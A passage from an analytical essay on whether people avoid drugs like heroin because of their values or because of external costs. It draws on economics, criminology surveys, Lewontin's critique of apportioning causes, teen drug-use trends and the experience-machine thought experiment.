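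Endorsement also can't remove the problem of learning, because people learn what to endorse. Someone who heard every year at school that only weak people take drugs may later reflect on her aversion and approve of it for that very reason. Christman tries to address this by requiring that the reflection be free of distorting influences, including an education that leaves little room for questions, but it is hard to say how much room is enough. He also discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who had a strict Christian upbringing and is in love with his cousin. Jude tells himself that his concern for her is platonic, so what he endorses on reflection is a poor guide to what he wants.

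### Fixed tastes

Some economists would avoid these questions by leaving values out of the explanation. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. When two people behave differently, the economist should look for a difference in their incomes or the prices they face. Stigler and Becker use "price" broadly, to cover whatever someone has to give up.

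In their account a heroin user wants euphoria, and heroin is a means of producing it. Using it today makes euphoria harder to produce later, because it runs down what they call "euphoric capital". If the user's time is the only other thing that goes into producing euphoria, its full price is

π = w/MP + A

where w is what an hour of the user's time is worth, MP is the euphoria that one more hour would produce, and A is the cost that today's euphoria adds to euphoria in the future. (With good music, A is subtracted, because listening trains the ear and makes later listening more rewarding.) Suppose that an hour is worth $20 and produces one unit of euphoria, while A is $300. Then the full price is $320, and someone who would pay at most $100 stays away. If a medicine removed the addictive effect, the price would fall to $20 and she would start.

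Stigler and Becker say that people might abstain from heroin only because they anticipate its addictive effects. This explains abstinence by cost alone, and it implies that the medicine would create many new users. If someone took the medicine and still refused heroin, an economist could continue to treat her tastes as fixed by adding another price, such as guilt. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they recommend choosing between it and the usual view by which is more useful. So an economist who explains abstinence entirely by prices has chosen to look for prices first, which doesn't show that abstainers lack values.

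### Shame as a price

Criminologists have treated guilt as a cost of crime. In *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, Grasmick and Bursik (1990) analysed interviews with about 350 adults in an American city, who were asked whether they expected to cheat on their taxes, steal something worth less than $20, or drive after drinking a moderate amount. For each offence, people rated how likely they were to feel guilty and how big a problem the guilt would be. Grasmick and Bursik multiplied the two ratings to measure the threat of shame, and measured the threats of legal punishment and of losing other people's respect in the same way.

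Shame and legal punishment each predicted fewer intended offences of all three kinds, even after adjusting for past offending. With other factors held at middling values, the estimated chance that someone intended to drive after drinking fell from 39% at the lowest level of shame to 4% at the highest. For legal punishment, it fell from 37% to about 5%. The threat of losing other people's respect had no significant effect. These were stated intentions from a single interview, and people who plan to drive home drunk may talk themselves out of feeling guilty, so their intentions could partly explain their lower shame.

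Shame also seems able to deter people even when nobody else would know. Tibbetts (1997), in *Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions*, found that students who expected to feel ashamed even if nobody else knew were less willing to shoplift or drive drunk.

A woman's private shame about using heroin is an unpleasant consequence she expects, but it is not an external cost, because it comes from her own preferences. A government can abolish a fine without changing anyone's opinions, whereas removing her shame would require changing how she feels about using heroin. If the thought experiment about vanishing penalties removes shame too, it also removes much of her objection to heroin, and the cost explanation becomes true by definition.

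Her aversion may still have external origins. *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law* (Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey, 1991) compared surveys of Oklahoma City residents from before and after the start of an anti-littering campaign. The share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty if they littered rose from 37% in 1982 to 67% in 1989. Two surveys can't show that the campaign caused the change, but a rise that large in seven years suggests that people can learn shame quite quickly. The share who thought they would probably litter fell by much less, from 39% to 31%, so much of the new guilt may have been among people who weren't going to litter anyway.

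### Costs that only some people mind

Some consequences of drug use, unlike prison or poverty, deter only people with particular concerns. A mother may refuse heroin because she expects it would make her neglect her children. A parent who didn't care about his children could expect the same neglect and not be deterred. The mother's reason for refusing depends on both her love for her children and what she expects heroin to do.

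If she became certain that her children would be equally well looked after, she might accept the heroin. Her aversion would then fail the test of persistence, and the cost explanation would seem to be correct. Yet she had refused out of love for her children, and that love would be as strong as before. Only her belief about what heroin would do to them would have changed. Her love is a value that concerns something the drug threatens, so it would no longer keep her from using heroin once the threat was gone. A value that concerns the drug itself, such as a conviction that intoxication is degrading, still would.

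Addiction is more complicated because it can change what a person cares about, as Hibbard feared methamphetamine would do to him. The model with fixed tastes can't account for this fear, because in it an addict wants what he always wanted and has to give up more to get it. So two people who say they avoid heroin because it is addictive could mean quite different things. If heroin became free for life and addicts never suffered withdrawal, someone who feared an expensive and painful habit would have little left to fear, but someone with Hibbard's worry would have as much reason as ever to stay away.

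### What is left to disagree about

Part of this dispute is about what the word "value" means. Two people can agree on every fact about Ruth, including what she would do in any situation, and still disagree about whether her dislike of wine is a value, because one judges by whether the dislike persists and the other by whether she endorses it. They can resolve this by saying which meaning they intend, but not by running an experiment. The same is true of whether private shame, or a mother's fear of neglecting her children, counts as a value or a cost.

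But people also disagree about what would happen if particular costs changed, and definitions can't settle that. Someone who says people avoid heroin because of their values may mean that few would start if it were legal. Someone else may agree with that prediction but expect heroin to become popular if it stopped being addictive. To find out whether they disagree, they would have to specify which costs they imagine removing, since ending arrests, providing a safe supply and curing addiction would each remove a different reason for refusing.

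They would also have to say whose behaviour they are predicting. If many people's aversions are learned and persistent, removing a cost could have little effect on adults who already have the aversion, but a much larger effect on children who grow up without the cost. For example, Ruth may never enjoy wine, but her daughter, who never saw her grandfather drunk, may like it very much.

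## Why can avoidance not be divided into a share for values and a share for costs?

Ruth's dislike of wine came from her father's drinking, and the woman at the party may have several reasons to refuse heroin. Even if values and costs both partly explain avoidance, there are usually no exact figures for how much each contributes, such as 70% values and 30% costs. A bigger or better survey would not change this.

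The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an article about genes and environment first published in 1974 (Lewontin, 2006). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, weighing the mortar against the bricks would tell us nothing about who built more of the wall.

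An effect can sometimes be divided into shares for each of its causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010), an essay from 1988, gives the example of a particle that accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force separately, one from mass and the other from charge, and see which is larger. This works because gravity pulls just as hard whether or not the particle is charged. Avoidance could be divided between values and costs if each had the same effect regardless of the other and neither caused the other, but both conditions probably fail for drugs.

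### Values and costs cause each other

Costs can lead to avoidance directly, since fear of arrest can keep someone off heroin whatever she thinks of it. Values can also lead to avoidance, but costs can shape those values, as when people learn their aversion from a ban or an overdose in the family. Statisticians call this indirect path, from costs through values to avoidance, mediation.

The diagram needs one more arrow, from values back to costs. People who condemn drugs vote for laws against them, shun users, and tend to choose friends who agree with them. A woman whose friends all despise heroin would lose most of them by using it, so her values have made the external cost of heroin higher for her than for someone with tolerant friends.

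Over several generations, values and costs produce each other. One voter's values hardly affect the drug law she lives under, but her parents' generation may have passed that law because they hated drugs. After growing up with the ban, she may conclude from it that the drug must be dangerous, as some of the young Swedes did about cannabis.

Lewontin gives an example of what goes wrong when researchers ignore such causal links. Genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and people they turn away earn less. A standard analysis would show only that economic success is heritable. Similarly, if people with strong objections to drugs rarely use them, a survey might credit the whole difference to their values, although some of it comes from what their friends would do to them if they used drugs.

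### Two barriers to drug use

Dividing avoidance into shares would be a problem even if neither values nor costs influenced how the other arose. The table gives invented percentages of people in a country who would use a drug, depending on whether they hold values against it and whether using it carries costs.

| | No costs | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| **No opposing values** | 60% | 20% |
| **Opposing values** | 10% | 5% |

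At present everybody has the values and faces the costs, so 5% use the drug. Removing the costs alone would raise this to 10%, a rise of 5 points. Removing the values alone would raise it to 20%, a rise of 15 points. Removing both would raise it to 60%, a rise of 55 points. The separate effects add up to only 20 points, so 35 of the 55 points are left over.

We could try removing the barriers one at a time and crediting each with the rise that follows. If we remove costs first, we credit 5 points to costs and 50 to values, but if we remove values first, we credit 40 to costs and 15 to values. So, using the same table, someone who favours the value explanation can truthfully say that costs account for 9% of the total rise, while an opponent can just as truthfully say 73%.

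Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points to costs and 32.5 to values. These add up to 55, but the split is a convention, because nothing about drugs makes the two orders equally important. Economists call such an average the Shapley value and use it for problems such as dividing a joint profit among partners. Removing the costs would not raise drug use by 22.5 points in either order, and a government that can abolish penalties but not values will only ever see the 5-point rise.

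The leftover 35 points are easier to understand as people. Assume that removing a barrier never makes anyone stop using the drug. Then at least 35 people in every 100 would refuse it as long as either barrier remained, and would accept it only if both were gone. One of them might be a mother who would refuse heroin for her children's sake even if it were legal and cheap, and who would be too afraid of prison to try it even if she cared about nobody. Each reason is enough by itself, so removing either one makes no difference to what she does. (Another 40 people in every 100 would refuse with neither barrier in place, perhaps because the drug doesn't interest them.)

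Avoidance could be divided into shares if the numbers were different. Suppose 40% of people used the drug when only costs deterred them, and 25% when only values did. Removing the costs would then raise use by 20 points and removing the values would raise it by 35, whichever was removed first. Lewontin calls this additivity and says that people often assume it without evidence. It is unlikely to hold for drugs that most people refuse, because someone who already has a good enough reason to abstain won't use the drug any less if she gains another.

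The table also leaves out the effect of costs on values. If the country abolished the costs, use would rise to 10% among adults who kept their values, but it could eventually approach 60% if later generations, like Ruth's daughter, never acquired those values. Removing the costs could therefore add 5 percentage points or as many as 55, depending on how long we wait.

Avoidance has *present dependence* on a cost if it would weaken once the person learned the cost was gone. It has *historical dependence* on a cost if the person would not have developed it without past exposure to that cost. In the example, only 5 in 100 people would start using the drug if the costs disappeared tomorrow, but many more might have grown up willing to use it if the costs had never existed.

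### Explaining differences between people

Researchers can rarely remove a barrier to see what happens. More often, they compare people who differ and use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation goes with each cause. Lewontin's main complaint was that researchers treat the result, which describes one population at one time, as a general account of causes.

Suppose everyone in the example faces the costs, but only half hold the values. Then 5% of those who hold the values use the drug, compared with 20% of the others. Values account for all of the difference between the groups and costs for none of it, because everyone faces the same costs. Yet removing the costs would raise average use from 12.5% to 35%.

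People in one country mostly live under the same heroin law, so a national survey could find that values predict who abstains and that the law predicts nothing, even if the law were keeping millions of people away from heroin. Genes can be misread in the same way. Lewontin points out that a trait can be completely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment changes, as when doctors treat inborn errors of metabolism.

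Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can make people less alike, and the table gives an example. With equal numbers of people in all four groups, the variance of the four rates (their average squared distance from the mean) is about 467. If the country abolishes the costs for everyone, half the people have a rate of 60% and the other half a rate of 10%, so the variance rises to 625. It rises because the penalties had made people without the values behave more like people with them.

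*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) argues that analysis of variance is badly suited even to measuring which cause is responsible for more of the variation in a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the effects an analysis reports with the factors a scientist could measure. Taylor is writing about crops and genes, but the distinction is also useful for studying drug avoidance. If people from religious homes use fewer drugs, we still don't know whether to credit their beliefs, their parents' supervision or their choice of friends.

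### What a regression leaves out

Another common approach is regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. In a second invented example, each person has a score for the costs she has seen attached to drugs, a score for how strongly she objects to them, and a score for how firmly she avoids them. The scores are related like this:

value = 0.8 × cost + independent variation

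avoidance = 0.5 × value + 0.1 × cost

If costs are 10 points higher in one town than in another, values there will be 8 points higher on average, which adds 4 points of avoidance. The costs also add 1 point directly, for a total effect of 5 points, or 0.5 for each point of cost.

A regression that includes both variables gives an effect of 0.5 for values and 0.1 for costs. The 0.1 is the effect of changing costs while everyone's values stay the same. It greatly understates how much of the avoidance came from costs, because four fifths of the effect of costs goes through values, which the regression holds fixed. The two estimates therefore don't show that values matter five times as much as costs.

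Leaving values out of the regression would give the right total of 0.5 here, but only because costs produce values. Suppose instead that values produce costs, because people choose friends who share their values. If both scores have the same spread, the equation cost = 0.8 × value + independent variation produces the same correlations, and the regression would again give 0.5 for values and 0.1 for costs. But raising everyone's costs by 10 points would now add only 1 point of avoidance, however long we waited. A researcher who has only these correlations from a survey at one time can't tell which situation she is looking at.

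Holding values fixed can also make the direct effect of costs look too small. A cautious temperament might make people object to drugs and also keep them off drugs for other reasons. Two women might object equally strongly, though one comes from a town with many addicts and the other from a town with none. The second woman didn't learn her objection from local addicts, so it is more likely to reflect a cautious temperament. If her caution keeps her off drugs as reliably as seeing addicts keeps the first woman off them, a researcher may wrongly conclude that seeing addicts makes no difference.

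Even a researcher who knows which way the arrows run may find that values and costs go together too closely to separate. Her estimates depend on people in whom the two come apart, such as someone who despises heroin but whose friends all use it happily. If there are few such people, the estimates will be imprecise. When the correlation between values and costs is r, the margin of error on each effect grows by a factor of

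1 / √(1 − r²)

compared with a survey in which they are unrelated. This factor is about 1.7 when r is 0.8 and about 3.2 when r is 0.95. A survey that could have put the direct effect of costs at 0.1, give or take 0.08, would then put it at 0.1, give or take 0.26. That is compatible with no direct effect at all, and also with one more than three times as large as the true one. She would need about ten times as many people to get the original precision back.

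### Penalties that change values

Economists face a similar problem. They usually assume that people respond to a fine or subsidy in the same way however much they care about others, and that concern for others has the same effect with or without the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption and test it against fifty experiments in which people could help others at some expense to themselves, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries.

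In their model, money and values together give a person a motive to contribute to a shared project. Leaving out her own return from the project, the strength of this motive when there is an incentive is

s + λ₀(1 + λc + sλm)

where s is the size of the incentive and λ₀ is the strength of her values when there is none. The mere presence of an incentive can change the effect of her values, which λc measures, and λm measures any further change as the incentive gets bigger. If both are zero, the formula reduces to s + λ₀, and we can say how much of her motive comes from money and how much from values. Otherwise the part that comes from values depends on the incentive.

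In one experiment, Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Without a bonus, the students gave about 37 units on average, while purely selfish players would have given 25. When the largest contributor could win a high bonus, they gave about 53, while selfish players would have given 50. So there is no single figure for how much generosity added. It was about 12 units without the bonus and about 3 with it, and the 3 could easily be due to chance.

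Incentives can also strengthen people's values, as they did in 31% of the studies. In an experiment in rural Colombia, villagers who depended on shared natural resources took less when they faced a small fine for taking too much, and the reduction was larger than the fine alone could explain.

These experiments were about generosity, but a penalty for drug possession might work in either way. Some people might take the penalty as a sign that their community thinks drug use is wrong. Others might start to see drug use as a gamble on getting caught, and stop thinking about whether it is wrong. Removing the penalty could then change people's values too, which makes it harder to imagine a world where the penalties are gone and everyone's values are the same.

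Some changes in preference last longer than others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the example of eating more pasta themselves after moving to Italy. If they kept eating it after going home, instead of returning to potatoes, their preferences had really changed and had not just depended on being in Italy. Ruth's dislike of wine is a lasting change. Laboratory experiments are usually too short to show whether an incentive has changed someone's preferences permanently.

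### Do threats matter less to people with moral objections?

In the table, costs reduce drug use by 40 points among people without opposing values, but by only 5 among people with them. Criminologists have looked for this pattern in real data, many of them to test situational action theory, which Per-Olof Wikström proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people's morals affect which actions they consider. Someone who would never think of stealing a coat has no reason to wonder whether the shop has cameras, so the risk of getting caught should mainly deter people with weaker objections.

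*An examination of the interaction between morality and deterrence in offending* (2015) tested this with 891 students, aged about 15, in the Swedish city of Halmstad. The students reported how often they had done any of 14 forbidden things in the past year, how wrong they thought various kinds of misbehaviour were, and how likely they thought they were to get caught. Among the half with weaker moral objections, each extra point on the scale for getting caught was associated with an offending score 0.84 points lower. Among the half with stronger objections, the score was only 0.14 points lower. The difference is large, but a higher expected risk of getting caught predicted less offending in both groups.

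Burkett and Ward (1993) found a similar result for drugs in *Note on Perceptual Deterrence, Religiously Based Moral Condemnation, and Social Control*. They followed 428 students at two public high schools, and the link between expecting punishment and avoiding marijuana was weakest among those who firmly believed that using it was a sin.

Other studies have had different results. *Morality, Self-Control, Deterrence, and Drug Use* surveyed 300 homeless young people in Canada and found no significant interaction between morality and deterrence. When the researchers divided the sample into three groups by morality, the expected risk of getting caught was related to soft drug use in the group with the strongest morals but not in the group with the weakest, the opposite of what was predicted. Morality itself had a strong effect on hard drug use but not on soft drug use.

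*What next for tests of the situational model of Situational Action Theory* (Hardie and Rose, 2025) reviewed 37 studies published between 2016 and 2020, eight of which tested whether deterrence depends on morality. Four fully supported the prediction, three partly supported it and one did not support it. Among 2,074 German students, for example, the risk of detection mattered only to those with middling morals. Among 2,157 Chinese students, the threat of punishment affected bullying more among those with stronger moral beliefs.

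Hardie and Rose suggest that the prediction may fail for behaviour that many people tolerate. People with weak objections may do it without thinking, so only those with stronger objections stop to consider it. This could help explain the results for soft drugs among homeless young people, and if it does, heroin should fit the original prediction better. But none of the eight tests was about heroin, and most were about shoplifting, bullying or offending in general.

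Two researchers with the same data could also disagree about how much morality changes the effect of a threat, if one measures the effect in percentage points and the other in proportions. In the invented table, costs reduce drug use by eight times as many percentage points among people without the values as among people with them. The proportional reductions are much closer, at two thirds in one group and half in the other. Of the 51 interactions that Hardie and Rose reviewed, 69% fully supported the theory. This rose to 85% when they left out studies that had used only non-linear methods, many of which measure effects in proportions.

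Where the pattern does appear, it could also have other explanations. *Deterrence and Morality* (1998), a dissertation from Washington State University, points out that people with strong morals may have more to gain from law-abiding alternatives. The threat of arrest might make no difference to a student with a good job and a loving family because she is content with her life as it is, whatever her moral views.

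The dissertation also tested a model in which the threat of punishment strengthens people's moral beliefs. If that happens with drugs, even a clear finding that threats don't affect people with moral objections would be easy to misread, because earlier threats may have helped produce those objections.

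## What can be learned by asking people why they abstain?

Many thousands of people have told researchers why they stay away from drugs, but most were American teenagers asked about marijuana. Heroin would suit the dispute better, but so few teenagers use it that a survey includes hardly any users to compare with the abstainers. Marijuana is less dangerous than heroin and much more widely tolerated, so people may refuse the two drugs for different reasons.

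### The reasons students give

Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American teenagers, has asked students who don't expect to use marijuana in the coming year why they won't. *Saying No to Marijuana* (Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008) used surveys of 82,106 students in their final year of high school from 1977 to 2005. More than 60% of those who planned to abstain cited physical or psychological damage, and more than 60% said they did not want to get high. Fewer than 25% mentioned the expense, the chance of a bad trip, or trouble getting the drug.

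Damage to health is a consequence students expect, so it seems to belong to the cost explanation. Not wanting to get high may reflect a value, but it may also be neither a value nor a cost. One student may think that intoxication is degrading. Another may simply have no interest in marijuana, even if using it wouldn't conflict with anything she cares about. *Attributions for Abstinence From Illicit Drugs by University Students* (Rosenberg, Baylen and colleagues, 2008) lists similar reasons for avoiding illicit drugs in general, including a lack of interest or curiosity, harm to health or grades, and conflict with the students' values or self-image.

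Indifference fits Turner's claim that a person who has never taken a drug has not been shaped by its reward, but it gives less support to the part of the argument about values. A student's lack of interest would not stop her from using a drug again if a friend talked her into trying it and she enjoyed it.

The low figures for expense and availability are easy to misread, because someone who doesn't want marijuana has no reason to find out what it costs. If more than 60% of students cited damage and more than 60% said they did not want to get high, at least a fifth must have given both reasons. Either reason might be enough to make these students abstain, so we can't tell what they would do if marijuana became harmless.

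People can also have a reason to abstain and not act on it. Terry-McElrath and colleagues found that half of the seniors who had used marijuana in the past year thought they should cut down or stop.

Interviews turn up reasons that a standard list might miss. In *Identity Formation, Marijuana and “The Self”*, a study of university students, a 19-year-old woman said her grandmother had promised her $5,000 if she stayed off drugs during high school. She had been tempted, and said she might still try marijuana. Another woman and her boyfriend had made a pact not to use it. She didn't know whether he had kept it, but she thought it made them different from other couples. The first woman's abstinence depended on the money, but the second might have kept her promise even if she had learned that her boyfriend had broken his.

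### Which reasons predict abstinence

One way to test a stated reason is to see whether the people who give it go on to abstain. Martz, Schulenberg, Patrick and colleagues (*Passing on Pot*, 2018) did this with 3,044 seniors who intended not to use marijuana in the next twelve months. A year later they checked who had used it, and they adjusted for the students' backgrounds and for risk factors at school.

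Among students who had never used marijuana, four reasons for abstaining predicted that they would continue to abstain: they feared becoming addicted, said that using marijuana was against their beliefs, disliked marijuana users, or had no friends who used it. Each reason could reflect a value or a cost.

Fear of addiction may be a fear of its expense or, as with Hibbard, of losing one's values. *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization*, a German study, also reports it as a common reason for abstaining. "It's against my beliefs" is the closest of the four to the value explanation, but a student could have acquired those beliefs from parents who had watched a relative's life fall apart. A student who dislikes marijuana users may have met some unpleasant ones, or may have picked up the dislike from friends who would drop him if he started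 using it.

Having no friends who use marijuana doesn't explain why someone would turn the drug down. It may mean that nobody has ever offered her any, that her friends would disapprove, or that she chose friends who share her views.

Damage to health is not among the four, even though it was one of the most common reasons, according to a summary of the study by HECAOD, a drug-prevention centre at Ohio State University. Fear of damage may still keep some students off marijuana. If most students worried about their health, whether or not they later used the drug, the worry would predict use as poorly as a national drug law that applies to everyone.

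Among students who had already used marijuana, the reason that predicted abstinence was not having enjoyed it. This complicates the view that people who abstain are resisting a reward, because these students had found little reward in the drug.

HECAOD also reports that about one in five of the students who had never used marijuana tried it within the year. Many would have left home or started college in that time, which removes some external costs, such as the risk of being caught by a parent. But it also brings new friends and more offers of marijuana, which could change what a student wants as well as what she can get away with.

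### Perceived risk and disapproval since 1975

Monitoring the Future asks students how much people risk harming themselves if they use a drug, which roughly matches the external-cost explanation, and whether they disapprove of adults using it, which roughly matches the values explanation. *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) calls perceived risk and disapproval important determinants of trends in use.

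The table below covers high-school seniors. The disapproval figures come from Monitoring the Future's *Trends in Disapproval of Drug Use in Grade 12* (2023). The usage figures come from *Explaining the Recent Decline in Marijuana Use* (Bachman, Johnston and colleagues, 1988) for the first two years and from *Illicit drug use*, a US government table, for the rest.

| Year | Disapproved of trying marijuana | Used marijuana in the past month | Disapproved of trying heroin |
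|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 47% | 27% | 92% |
| 1978 | 33% | 37% | 92% |
| 1980 | 39% | 34% | 94% |
| 1985 | 51% | 26% | 94% |
| 1990 | 68% | 14% | 95% |

Bachman and colleagues studied why marijuana use had started to fall. Students who played truant, went out many evenings a week or had little religious commitment were much more likely to use it, but these factors had not changed enough to account for the decline. Students also found marijuana about as easy to get as before. But perceived risk and disapproval of regular use had both risen a lot, and Bachman and colleagues concluded that use would not have fallen without these increases.

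Jessor, commenting on an earlier version of this argument, thought it plausible but "not yet compelling". Use might have fallen first, and students might then have come to believe that marijuana was harmful. Or teenagers might have become more conventional in general, and so both less interested in marijuana and more willing to believe warnings about it. The second possibility looks weaker because the students' general habits had changed little. On the first, Bachman and colleagues cite two studies that followed people for two to six months. In both, attitudes seemed to affect later drug use more than drug use affected later attitudes, although the effects could have run both ways.

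Even setting aside Jessor's doubts, it is unclear whether perceived risk or disapproval was responsible. Each student filled in one of five versions of the questionnaire, and the questions about risk and disapproval were in different versions, so no student answered both. The researchers therefore couldn't check whether students who disapproved of marijuana but thought it safe avoided it, and those students matter most for the value explanation.

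Disapproval of marijuana fell again between 1992 and 1997, from 70% to 51% of twelfth graders. Over the same period, monthly use among tenth graders rose from 8% to just over 20%.

Disapproval of heroin stayed between 91% and 97% from 1975 to 2008, even in the late 1970s, when only a third of seniors objected to trying marijuana. So the aversion to heroin seems to persist even when attitudes to drugs generally relax. But heroin was also illegal, addictive and disreputable throughout those years, and either explanation would predict a stable aversion if neither the values nor the costs changed.

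Cocaine is more informative because its reputation did change. In 1981, 75% of seniors disapproved of trying it. That share rose from 80% in 1986 to 87% in 1987 and 94% by 1991, as crack spread and its effects became easy to see. In 1990, 92% disapproved of trying crack and 88% of trying cocaine powder, so contempt for crack users may have extended to well-dressed powder users more than one might expect.

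Abstinence from marijuana and heavy use of it are both more common among seniors than they were in 1986, so a single trend in "attitudes to marijuana" would describe the change poorly. In 2025, 25.7% of seniors had used marijuana in the past year, as Marijuana Moment's *Teen Marijuana Use ‘Remained Stable’ As Legalization Expands, Federal Health Officials Acknowledge* reports, compared with 39% in 1986. The full report on the 2025 survey, by Miech, Patrick and colleagues (2026), found that 5.7% were using it daily or nearly every day. In 1986, 4.0% did. Daily or near-daily users have therefore gone from about a tenth of past-year users to more than a fifth.

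The recent decline also began differently from the one in the 1980s. Monthly use among tenth graders dropped from 16.6% in 2020 to 10.1% in 2021. Values rarely change that fast, and the pandemic had kept teenagers away from parties and each other. Richard Miech, who leads the survey, expected at least a partial rebound once the restrictions ended, but the University of Michigan's *Missing rebound* reported that use had fallen further by 2024.

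Perhaps some teenagers missed the usual age for a first joint and then got used to not smoking. An obstacle that no longer existed would have led to their abstinence, even though they had never learned to dislike marijuana. Other explanations are possible. Marijuana Moment reports that more students disapproved of occasional use in the 2025 survey, and that students have increasingly found marijuana hard to get. This makes changes in attitude and supply harder to tell apart now than in the 1980s.

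### Would you use it if it were legal?

For many years the survey also asked seniors what they would do if marijuana were legal to buy and use. In 2013, 56% said they still would not use it and 10% said they would try it, according to that year's report as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Perceived Effect of Legalization on Youth*. By 2019, those shares were 43% and 17%, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Attitudes of Young People Toward Legalization of Marijuana*. Most of the others already used marijuana or didn't know what they would do. Among students who said either that they would not use it or that they would try it, the share who would try it rose from 15% to 28%.

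This question is the closest a large survey has come to the thought experiment about vanishing penalties, but it removes only the legal penalty. Legal marijuana could still harm a student's memory or upset her mother, so the 43% who would refuse it include people whose reasons are entirely about costs. The 17% are better evidence for the cost explanation, since the law, or something that goes with it, seems to be stopping them.

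The change between 2013 and 2019 is harder to explain if people's values are fixed and only the law varies. Several states legalised marijuana for adults in those years. Miech suggested in the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Growing Number of Teens Would Try Marijuana If It Were Legal* (2018) that students may take legalisation as a sign that marijuana is safe, much as some young Swedes took the ban as a sign that it is dangerous. If he is right, seeing other states legalise marijuana may have changed what students in 2019 thought of the drug before they were asked to imagine it being legal.

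Use did not rise with these intentions. Among tenth graders, monthly use was 18.0% in 2013 and 18.4% in 2019. The students who had become willing may still have been waiting for the law to change, but it is also possible that saying "I'd try it" takes no commitment and means little. The one in five never-users in the follow-up study who tried marijuana within a year had recently said they didn't intend to, so teenagers can mispredict their own drug use even when they aren't asked to imagine different circumstances.

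The survey dropped the question in 2022 because marijuana's legal status was changing across the country, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Attitudes Toward Legalization of Marijuana Among US 12th Graders*.

### Pleasure from a machine or a pill

Philosophers have asked people whether they would accept a reward that carried no penalties. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. While connected, you would believe the experience was real. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. If he is right, their refusal supports the value explanation, because using the machine would not risk arrest, illness or poverty.

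Most people refuse the experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality. But *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that about a third of those who refused seemed not to accept the terms of the story. For example, people worry that the machine might break down, although the story says that it works perfectly. The same could easily happen with drugs. Someone who agrees to imagine harmless heroin may still be thinking about overdoses when she turns it down, and researchers surveying her would then count a fear of consequences as a value.

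Other people said they would refuse to connect to Nozick's machine because they couldn't leave a husband and son, or because they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers set these answers aside because Nozick was asking what is good for the person connected. The answers are good evidence here, though, because attachment to other people is the kind of value that Hibbard and Turner had in mind.

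People may also refuse because they prefer things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling people that they were already connected to a machine and could leave. Only 3 of the 24 who read one version of this story chose reality. The sample was tiny, and critics note that his story differs from Nozick's in other ways. De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that this bias and a dislike of risk may account for much of the reluctance to connect.

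The same bias could affect drug avoidance. Suppose the woman at the party learned that her tap water had always contained a harmless drug that made her happier. She might not want the water company to remove it, even though she would never have agreed to start taking it. Her refusal to start would then be partly due to habit, which is neither an external cost nor much of a value.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, disputes the claim that people's answers mostly reflect bias. When he asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, more than 90% chose the one in touch with reality, though he didn't let them answer that the two were equally good. Even if people value reality, his result is little evidence of whether they would give some of it up for more pleasure, which is closer to what a drug offers.

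Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with an "experience pill". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The encyclopedia argues that the two offers aren't comparable, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, perhaps as amphetamines or cocaine do. The pill may therefore be a poor test of Nozick's argument, but this similarity makes it a better guide than the machine to people's attitudes toward drugs.

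A majority for the pill is striking when so few Americans used cocaine even near the height of its popularity. External costs could explain the difference, since cocaine carries penalties and people can imagine the pill without any. But nobody has lost a relative to the pill, and no school warns children about it, so someone with a strong learned aversion to heroin might feel none towards an experience pill. Researchers could test this by offering half their participants the pill and the other half the same pill under the name "harmless heroin". If far fewer people accepted the heroin, either they doubted that it was harmless or the name itself put them off.

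The 47% who did not accept the pill give some support to the value explanation, but less if many of them doubted the story or were sticking with what they were used to.

### What abstainers can't tell us

People don't always know why they do things. Weijers asked his students to justify their choices, but he accepts that a justification may not be the real reason, because the main cause of a judgement can be unconscious. A student who has long felt uneasy about drugs may not look for an explanation until she has to give one on a questionnaire, and damage to her health is an obvious one to give.

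Health is also a respectable reason to give. A 17-year-old boy may find it easier to write that marijuana harms the lungs than that he is scared of his father or that nobody has ever invited him to a party. This makes changes in stated reasons hard to interpret. Before marijuana use began to fall around 1980, a growing share of students who had quit named physical or psychological damage as a reason. They may have become more afraid of such damage, or health warnings may have given them a better answer to a question they had always found difficult.

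Following people over time, as Martz and colleagues did, helps a little. If students who say marijuana is against their beliefs are more likely to abstain a year later, they probably aren't saying it just to make a good impression. But their beliefs may not be why they abstain, since a cautious temperament could lead them both to give that answer and to avoid the drug.

Researchers can't use a survey of this kind to ask people directly about historical dependence. Ruth can say whether she would drink wine if her doctor promised that it was safe, because she only has to imagine a different evening. She could only guess whether she would like wine if her father had been sober, because she has no memory of growing up in that family and would be consulting feelings she got from growing up in her own. She might reason that people with sober fathers usually enjoy wine, so she probably would too.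 That may well be true, but it is a conclusion about other people that a researcher could reach without asking her.

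## What happens to avoidance when the costs are removed?

Governments and clinics sometimes change what drug use costs, and researchers can then see what people do instead of asking them to imagine it.

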